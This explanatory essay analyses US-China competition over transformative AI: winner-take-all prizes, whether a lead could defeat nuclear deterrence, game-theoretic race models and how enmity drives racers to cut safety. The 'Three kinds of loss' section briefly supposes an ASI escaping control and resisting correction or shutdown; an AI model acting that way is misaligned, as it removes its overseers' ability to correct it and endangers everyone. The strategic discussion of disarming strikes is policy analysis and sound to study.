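# Winner-take-all dynamics and bargaining among states competing to develop transformative AI

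## What the states are competing for

The United States and China are competing to develop artificial intelligence (AI), and many people in American politics and industry describe the competition as a race that only one country can win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" to show how far this view has spread. It is based on the expectation that the first state to build sufficiently powerful AI will be able to dominate the others permanently. Many experts doubt this. But governments that expect it will act on it whether or not it is true, and their belief affects how much risk they accept, which treaties they sign and what they might do to a rival that seems close to success.

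### The technology

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's examples include AI that could do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that drives such a change, and AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs at about the cost of hiring people. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also qualify if their effects were large enough, so AI could transform relations between states while remaining worse than people at many tasks.

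Readers tend to underestimate how large a change transformative AI would be. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment over recorded history, and the industrial revolution moved them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Some economists set the bar higher than a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines the term as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans, and notes that this transformation has not yet occurred.

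The narrower term artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers usually place artificial general intelligence (AGI) between today's systems and ASI. AGI would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues think ASI could follow AGI quickly, because AI that does AI research would help build its successor.

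ASI does not exist yet, although official American language now suggests otherwise. An executive order of September 2026 directed US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force, according to *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, a December 2026 article from VOV, Vietnam's national radio. So when Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in November 2026 that the United States leads the world in superintelligence, he was referring to AI in general.

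### The contestants

Most analysts write about two contestants. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model only two states on the grounds that few places have the computing infrastructure and talent that ASI would need. The leader is the state ahead in the race, and the laggard is the state behind. The United States currently leads China by some months, at least on tests of what the best models can do. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

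It is also uncertain whether both states are racing all-out. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to ASI. They note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China, which would be odd in such a race.

Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, observes that the ability to build new models, and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses, sits mainly in private laboratories, which increasingly rival states in power. A government that wants to slow AI development therefore has to slow its companies, and so far the United States has not tried to. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits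 but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop.

The role of companies also makes it less clear who would control the technology if the United States won the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that control of ASI could fall to one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment, and that whoever held it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners.

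Most other states can only choose whose AI to depend on. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses its title phrase to mean how far a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and predicts that nations with less of it will fall behind strategically and have to accept the risks of foreign supply. China has used the problem of dependence to argue for its own leadership. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities, though any that relied on Chinese AI would still depend on a foreign supplier.

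### A shared prize and a prize for the first

Whether the runner-up in a contest gains or loses can depend on how the prize is divided. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth 100, and effort costs each of them its square divided by 100. One puts in 60 units of effort, at a cost of 36, and the other puts in 40, at a cost of 16. If they share the prize in proportion to effort, they receive 60 and 40, and each is 24 ahead after costs. If the whole prize instead goes to whoever put in more, the same efforts leave the first contestant 64 ahead and the second 16 behind.

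The difference between sharing a prize in proportion to effort and giving it all to the leader is sharpest when the contestants are close. If the prize is worth 100 and the efforts are 51 and 49, the runner-up gets 49 under sharing. If the leader takes everything, the runner-up gets nothing, though three more units of effort would have won all 100. A contest is winner-take-all when the first to succeed gets nearly all the value and the others get little or nothing.

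*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) uses the same cost rule as this example to compare the two kinds of contest, in theory and in the laboratory. It adds luck by multiplying each contestant's effort by a random factor. When luck plays a modest part, contestants who reason correctly put in about 71 units each if the winner takes all, and about 35 if they share. At 71 units, each contestant's cost is 50, which equals their average winnings, so competing uses up the whole value of the prize. Under sharing, each can expect to come out 38 ahead. More luck narrows the gap in effort to 50 units against 31. The laboratory participants also put in the most effort when the best performer won everything.

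The analogy with states is loose. A participant who loses in an experiment has only wasted some effort, but a state that loses a winner-take-all race could lose the ability to decide its own affairs, which it had before the race began. It would then be in a position of subordination, with its security and sovereignty dependent on a rival's goodwill. Cason and colleagues cite experiments in which weaker contestants give up against a stronger one to save their effort. That is sensible for a weak participant, but a state that gave up would still have to live under whatever the winner decided.

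Roussel and colleagues measure how unevenly the prize is split with the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage over the loser) to 1 (winner-take-all). It is higher when the rivals are hostile and when victory turns quickly into military strength, and lower when the benefits of ASI spill over to the loser. The winner's advantage from transformative AI need not be near 1. The industrial revolution transformed the world, but its technologies spread gradually, and Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spread the same way, other states could probably keep up militarily.

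The strong claim is that AI will give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to prevail over all other states indefinitely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the word "race" is apt only if such an advantage exists, because a race needs a finish line. Competition for higher gross domestic product, for example, has no finish line and isn't called a race. They add that losing would be much less frightening without such an advantage, because the losing states could at least resist domination together and might eventually catch up.

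### Three kinds of loss

Subordination harms one state and benefits its rival. Katzke and Futerman treat being at an adversary's total mercy as a worst case for any state that puts its own survival first. American advocates of racing fear a world under Chinese control, and their calls for lasting American military superiority give Beijing reason to fear a world under American control.

States also risk a disaster that harms everyone. The usual example is loss of control, in which an ASI pursues goals that nobody meant to give it and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Roussel and colleagues call this a public cost because it falls on the developer and the rival alike, and they let it exceed everything a state could gain by winning. A shared danger does not necessarily make competitors careful. In Gan's model, each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger its speed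 creates, but gets the whole prize if it arrives first. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research.

The remaining loss is war, which could come from an attempt to avoid either of the others. A state that is behind might attack the leader's data centres to escape subordination, or any state might attack them because it thought the project would end in catastrophe. An attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is called preventive. It could happen before anyone had built ASI, and even if ASI would never have given anyone dominance, because a government would only have to believe that it would. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to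 war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

Distinguishing these losses matters because a government's decisions depend on how it ranks them. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States on the verge of ASI. It sees a 10% chance that its own ASI would escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance and human extinction equally bad, it builds ASI because 20% is the greater risk.

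That result depends heavily on the ranking. If China would run the same one-in-ten risk of losing control, holding back carries a 2% risk of common disaster and an 18% risk of subordination. A government should then hold back if it considers the disaster more than 2.25 times as bad as subordination. People have ranked the two in opposite ways. In the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", subordination is the worse outcome. The physicist Arthur Compton said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere.

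### Two games

Writers on AI races often borrow from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend is always a little disappointed.

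In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but defects if it expects the other to. For rivals in AI, defecting means racing. The table gives one state's payoffs in each game, and its rival faces the same ones. The prisoner's dilemma numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the trust dilemma numbers come from Katzke and Futerman. Only the order of the numbers within a column is meaningful.

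| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| This state races, the rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| This state holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

If the rival races, racing is the better reply in both games (2 against 0 in one, 1 against 0 in the other). If the rival holds back, racing is still better in the prisoner's dilemma, 4 against 3, so the only equilibrium is a race. In the trust dilemma, restraint is the better reply to restraint, 10 against 2, so mutual restraint is a second equilibrium. Two states in a trust dilemma mainly need good evidence that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state with such evidence learns only that it can safely cheat, so an agreement also needs penalties.

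Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma therefore depends largely on what a state gets by racing alone, which depends in part on the size of the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma in the table. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race is so dangerous, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint, so a state whose rival holds back loses nothing by cheating. This makes the game a borderline trust dilemma at best. Katzke and Futerman grant that ASI would be decisive but still find a clear trust dilemma, because in their view even a lone racer risks war, loss of control and the collapse of its own political system. Someone who expects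 ASI to be both decisive and easy to control would reject both of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes and leave the payoff for racing alone at 4.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three groups. The first expects that the first state with artificial superintelligence (ASI) will dominate the rest. The second expects ASI to escape control and destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The third expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order. Whether AI is winner-take-all is thus an open question. If it is, or if enough governments think so, would a lagging state accept losing, or would it sabotage or attack the leader? And is there any agreement that the leader would sign while it still expected to win, and that the lagging state could trust once it could no longer enforce it?

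## Whether a lead in AI could become lasting dominance

In most technologies, a lead of a few months is worth little to a state because rivals soon catch up. Some people expect AI to be different because AI speeds up AI research, so a lead would widen by itself. They think the lead would then carry over into economic output, weapons and finally the ability to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Mateusz, in a post for the organisation Convergence Analysis, traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Bostrom's definition sets no duration, so a state could meet it for a year or two and then lose its lead.

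Mateusz also separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage from the claim that the United States could gain it in present circumstances, soon enough to justify the investment. Someone can accept the first claim and still doubt that any real state could gain the advantage.

### How a small lead could grow

AI can speed up its own development through better algorithms, better chips and faster chip production, according to Rendall and colleagues. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

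A tenfold acceleration in research would make a short lead matter more. A state that achieved it six months before its rival would make about five years' worth of progress, at today's pace, before the rival's research sped up at all. For this reason, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* rejects the idea that the first state to cross a fixed threshold becomes supreme. Dominance depends on the gap in capabilities, so a China whose AI always stayed nearly as good as America's would be unlikely to lose its standing.

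The best-known case for a large gap between the leader and its rivals is Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time.

### How long an economic lead must last

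A state could also become dominant without threatening anyone, by outgrowing all the others, a route examined in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Output has doubled about every 30 years in recent history, and countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. AI that could do both mental and physical work would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration.

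Suppose two economies start at the same size. The laggard grows at 3% a year, and the leader grows faster because it has AI that the laggard cannot copy.

| Leader's growth | Leader's size relative to the laggard after one year | Time until the leader has 90% of their joint output | Time until it has 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 1.3 times | 9.4 years | 19.7 years |
| Doubling every year | 1.9 times | 3.3 years | 6.9 years |
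| Doubling every month | about 4,000 times | 3.2 months | 6.7 months |

A state that starts level with its rivals needs between six and seven doublings of output to reach 99% of the total, so its lead has to last that long. Aschenbrenner expects growth in the tens of percent a year, and at that rate the leader would take a decade to become ten times as large. Forethought guesses that physical capital could double in about a year soon after AGI. At that speed, a six-month lead would leave the leader about 40% larger, which is useful but far from dominance. A lead of a few months would be enough only if output doubled every few weeks, which Forethought considers plausible near the limits of technology but not at the start.

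The table also assumes that the laggard never gets the technology. If it did, and both economies then grew at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs would stay constant. If growth instead sped up as output rose, the ratio would keep rising, because the larger economy would always grow faster. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback from output to growth. Suppose the economies start at 60 and 40 and k is 0.001, which gives initial growth rates of 6% and 4% a year. After 10 years they reach 150 and 67, and after 15 years 600 and 100. After 16.6 years the larger one produces more than 99% of the total, although both follow the same equation. Shortly afterwards the equation gives infinite output, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth.

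Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

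A leader that stopped trading would lose a lot of output at first, since no country can make advanced chips alone. In Forethought's scenario, output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere, so the leader's share stays the same. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover the loss in about 19 months. Its dominance could still be temporary, because growth would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Forethought responds that the leader could, before then, claim resources that nobody owns, above all the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

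### Weapons and the nuclear deterrent

A large economy does not by itself give a state control over others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, but nuclear-armed rivals could still retaliate. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also have removed its rivals' ability to retaliate, and would decide their fate.

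Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to argue for the stronger outcome. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would match the Gulf War gap, and a six-month lead would be worth about five years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the example supports dominance in a non-nuclear war but is weak evidence about a contest between the United States and China, which both have them.

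Nuclear-armed states deter one another with a secure second strike, the ability to devastate an attacker with the weapons that survive its attack. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how a state might defeat this capability by destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles that survived.

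Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile, as Aschenbrenner expects. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates how quickly defences could become outdated. In its scenario, by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires.

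In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a rival has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. In one example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins the spending contest. If AI lowered the leader's cost per interceptor to $100,000 while the laggard still paid $1 million per missile, the advantage would reverse. Large savings are possible because much of the cost of aerospace hardware is mental work. At two launch companies, research and development account for 28% to 48% of spending. But the example needs a hundredfold cut in the price of interceptors, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in military hardware costs by the mid-2030s, which would make an interceptor as expensive as the missile it stops.

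### Why a lead might leak away

The arguments for dominance depend on the leader keeping its advantage to itself. Forethought doubts this part of its own case most. Laggards can copy what the leader had to discover, and even a published result can help them. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a single graph of performance against computing power made similar systems much easier to build. Selling access to a model also lets rivals train their own models on its output.

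The leader would have strong commercial reasons to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' advice to firms abroad. In Forethought's example, American AI teaches German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales and give up growth at home in exchange for a larger share of the world's output. Forethought thinks a bloc of American allies might restrict such sales to authoritarian rivals by extending existing controls on chip exports.

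Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner, a strong advocate of racing, partly agrees. He wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so weak that China could easily steal the key algorithms or the finished models and match American capabilities, and he concludes that the laboratories need much stricter security. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI does the research, because no human would then hold the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. If that is right, leaks are most damaging before AI automates research, when the leader still depends on thousands of employees.

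Secrecy would not solve the problem of slow adoption, which the political scientist James Fearon discusses in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND. AI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train forces to use it. Those people have conflicting interests and private information, and more intelligence does not remove the conflicts. Security officials told Pruet and colleagues much the same in interviews. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone facing a feast with their jaw wired shut.

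Slow adoption hinders the leader's military plans more than its AI research, because software can improve without new factories. It also gives the laggard time to respond, because other states can see the leader's building programme before it is finished.

### Whether a rival could still retaliate

Fearon argues mainly that nuclear weapons changed what power can achieve. Before them, a small state could not defend itself against a determined great power without a strong ally. North Korea has less than a tenth of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares earlier conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state whose survival is at stake will usually bid more than a richer rival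 with less to lose. By this argument, even a leader with 99% of world output could not simply dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival.

To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would have to disarm its rival with near certainty. Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. At 99% for each submarine it rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one submarine survives, carrying as many as 200 warheads. The attacker would also have to destroy the silos, bombers and mobile launchers at almost the same moment. It could not rehearse the attack on the real target, so it could not know whether its estimates were right.

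The defender also has cheap ways to respond, many of which do not require advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention covering roads with netting, building decoy launchers and driving real launchers faster. The defender can also disconnect its communications networks from outside systems, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Britain's submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Missile defence remains expensive, and American planners are discussing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered another way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon suggests that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's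 country in advance. Pimpale's comparison of missile and interceptor costs does not cover such weapons.

The strongest reply to Fearon is that his countermeasures take time to put in place, and a laggard must know that it needs them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI improved faster than states could adapt, the leader might have a period in which its rival was exposed. As a precedent, they note that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, though it never came close to being able to destroy them all. Better AI analysis of existing satellite and signals data could open such a period without any visible construction, so the laggard might not notice. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that weapons progressed slowly enough in the past for rivals to protect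 their forces, and that automated military research could end this.

Specialists also disagree about how much protection a few surviving nuclear weapons give. Many academics think destroying 90% of a rival's arsenal is nearly worthless, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long aimed to limit damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A state leading in AI that held the second view might act more boldly with a partial advantage, even if it could not destroy its rival's whole arsenal.

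Fearon's argument applies only to states with well-designed nuclear forces. Most countries have none, and a state leading in AI could put far more pressure on them. Fearon also accepts that the first state to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital.

### What dominance would require

For one state to gain lasting dominance over all others, including nuclear powers, all of the following would have to be true:

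1. AI speeds up research enough to turn a lead of months into a gap of many years in capability.
2. The leader keeps its methods and products from rivals for as long as it needs.
3. The leader turns better AI into factories, weapons and trained forces while it is still ahead.
4. The leader can prevent nuclear retaliation, or can coerce nuclear-armed states in some way that their weapons do not deter.
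5. Rivals do not stop the project by attack or sabotage, and do not protect their own forces in time.
6. The leader's government trusts its advantage enough to act on it, and is willing to.
7. The advantage survives after technology spreads or stops improving.

These conditions tend to occur together, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the chance of dominance. Very fast progress in AI would make most of them easier to meet, because rivals would have less time to copy the leader, develop countermeasures or attempt sabotage. Most disagreement about dominance therefore comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

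The ability to prevent nuclear retaliation is the most contested condition, and Fearon's argument is stronger as long as rivals have several years to adapt. Aschenbrenner's case depends on unspecified inventions as well as better versions of known sensors and drones. Fearon objects that if people may imagine any capability, they can no longer discuss policy, because no defence would be enough. Rendall and colleagues point out that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. It is reasonable to conclude that known technologies are unlikely to disarm a prepared nuclear power, and that nobody can reliably estimate the probability that unknown ones could.

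Whether the leading state could keep the technology from spreading is almost as contested, and depends more on that state's own choices. Its willingness to act deserves more attention. Winter-Levy and Lalwani ask whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would then launch hundreds of warheads on that basis. They add that American superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan did not produce political control, so even a state that could defeat its opponents might be unable to govern them.

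### Why a false belief still matters

Governments have to decide how to respond to a rival's lead before they know whether dominance is possible, and a sceptical government can behave much like a convinced one. Even if it gives its rival only a 10% chance of achieving dominance, it should still act to prevent it, provided that acting would work and that subordination would be more than ten times as bad as the harm from acting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) traces the pressure on America's adversaries to attack preventively to three beliefs: that dominance is possible, that the United States is on course for it, and that Washington would use it to destroy them. Weakening any one of these beliefs would reduce the pressure to attack.

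A state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent can also protect it in ways that make war more likely. It will build more warheads, disperse its launchers and perhaps let lower-ranking officers order a launch. These measures make a disarming strike harder, but they also bring more accidents, more hostility and less time to decide in a crisis. Pimpale expects these reactions to start before anyone has built systems that could disarm a rival.

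Belief in a permanent prize can also push states to race carelessly. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* treats the winner's advantage as nearly endless and concludes that each side would have to release an unfinished, unsafe system to stop the other from releasing one first. That conclusion depends on the premise, but a government that accepts the premise will feel the same pressure even if it is wrong. Mateusz suggests that two states racing for an advantage neither could reach might end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons on both sides and a higher risk of a war that neither could win.

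## How the size of the prize changes the risks that racers take

A racing state can often save time by skipping precautions, and the temptation to do so grows with the difference between winning and losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this temptation, which most later work extends. Its racers are "teams", which can stand for companies or states.

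### The basic model

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

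The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, two teams differ in capability by 3.3 on average, so a weak team usually can't win by being reckless. If µ is 0.1, capabilities are nearly equal and the more reckless team almost always wins.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if any AI causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, which measures how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is how a government might see a winner-take-all race. Enmity equals the harm of losing divided by the harm of a disaster, with both harms measured relative to winning. A government that considers a disaster four times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.25.

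Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues think it is close to the position of real AI developers, who know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. All teams are then in the same situation, so in the equilibrium they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

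1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more. The expected gain is ε × se/µ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
3. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With two teams and µ = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 1 and removes the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ still at 1, the risk is 80%.

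### What racers know about each other

When each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, a strong team can take more precautions because it will probably win, while a weak team takes more risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third, and the average risk of disaster is 67%.

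If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the two best teams matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the laggard has to drop to 0.2 to draw level. Winning at that level is worth 0.2 to the laggard, and so is letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so the laggard has no reason to go lower. If the leader chose 0.5, the laggard could draw level at 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get from losing. The leader therefore sets its safety level at the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

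The table shows the probability of disaster for two teams with µ = 1.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Information about the teams' capabilities increases it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Without that information, a team has to choose a safety level that suits its average prospects, but a team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a reason to take less care over safety.

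Whether public or private information is safer depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much capability matters relative to recklessness. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer, because a leader that sees a gap of 0.5 or more can take full precautions. When capability matters much more than recklessness, private information is safer. With µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk is about 1% if each team knows only its own capability and about 10% if all capabilities are public. This is because a dangerous winner requires both teams to be weak when information is private, but only requires them to be close in capability when it is public, which happens more often.

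Extra competitors usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case, a bigger field makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took large risks. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

### Racers who would prefer a disaster

An enmity above 1 would mean that a team prefers a disaster to its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but do not analyze it. Anyone who takes "Better dead than Red" literally has this preference, so it matters for states that fear subordination.

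The no-information formula still works when enmity (e) is above 1, since nothing in its derivation limits e. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 2, the safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. As enmity rises without limit, safety falls towards zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that racers who think coming second is infinitely bad will rationally dismantle their safety guardrails.

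If enmity were above 1 and capabilities were public, a laggard would also be willing to drop every precaution, because it would prefer certain disaster to losing. It would have no reason to share safety research with the leader and might even try to make the leader's project less safe. The other two models in this section also keep enmity at or below 1, so they are least reliable for the most hostile races.

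### How decisive a small lead is

In the 2013 model, the racer with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 in score gives the leader a 52% chance when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. As m approaches infinity, the model approaches the 2013 one.

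More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. If luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so public information becomes safer than private information. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly to a fall in decisiveness, because the weak ones still want to take risks. In the case plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

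The warning about information therefore holds only for highly decisive races, and it is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier version of the same work, suggests that decisiveness depends on how the technology advances. If transformative AI comes from adding computing power to known algorithms, a small lead in resources is likely to decide the race. If researchers do not know which algorithms will work, a racer that is behind may find the right one first.

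Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build more missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about Soviet forces might have prevented this build-up. In the satellite race, however, information sped up the American effort. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Washington now knew that its rival was slightly ahead, so it gave its own delayed programme priority and launched a satellite four months later.

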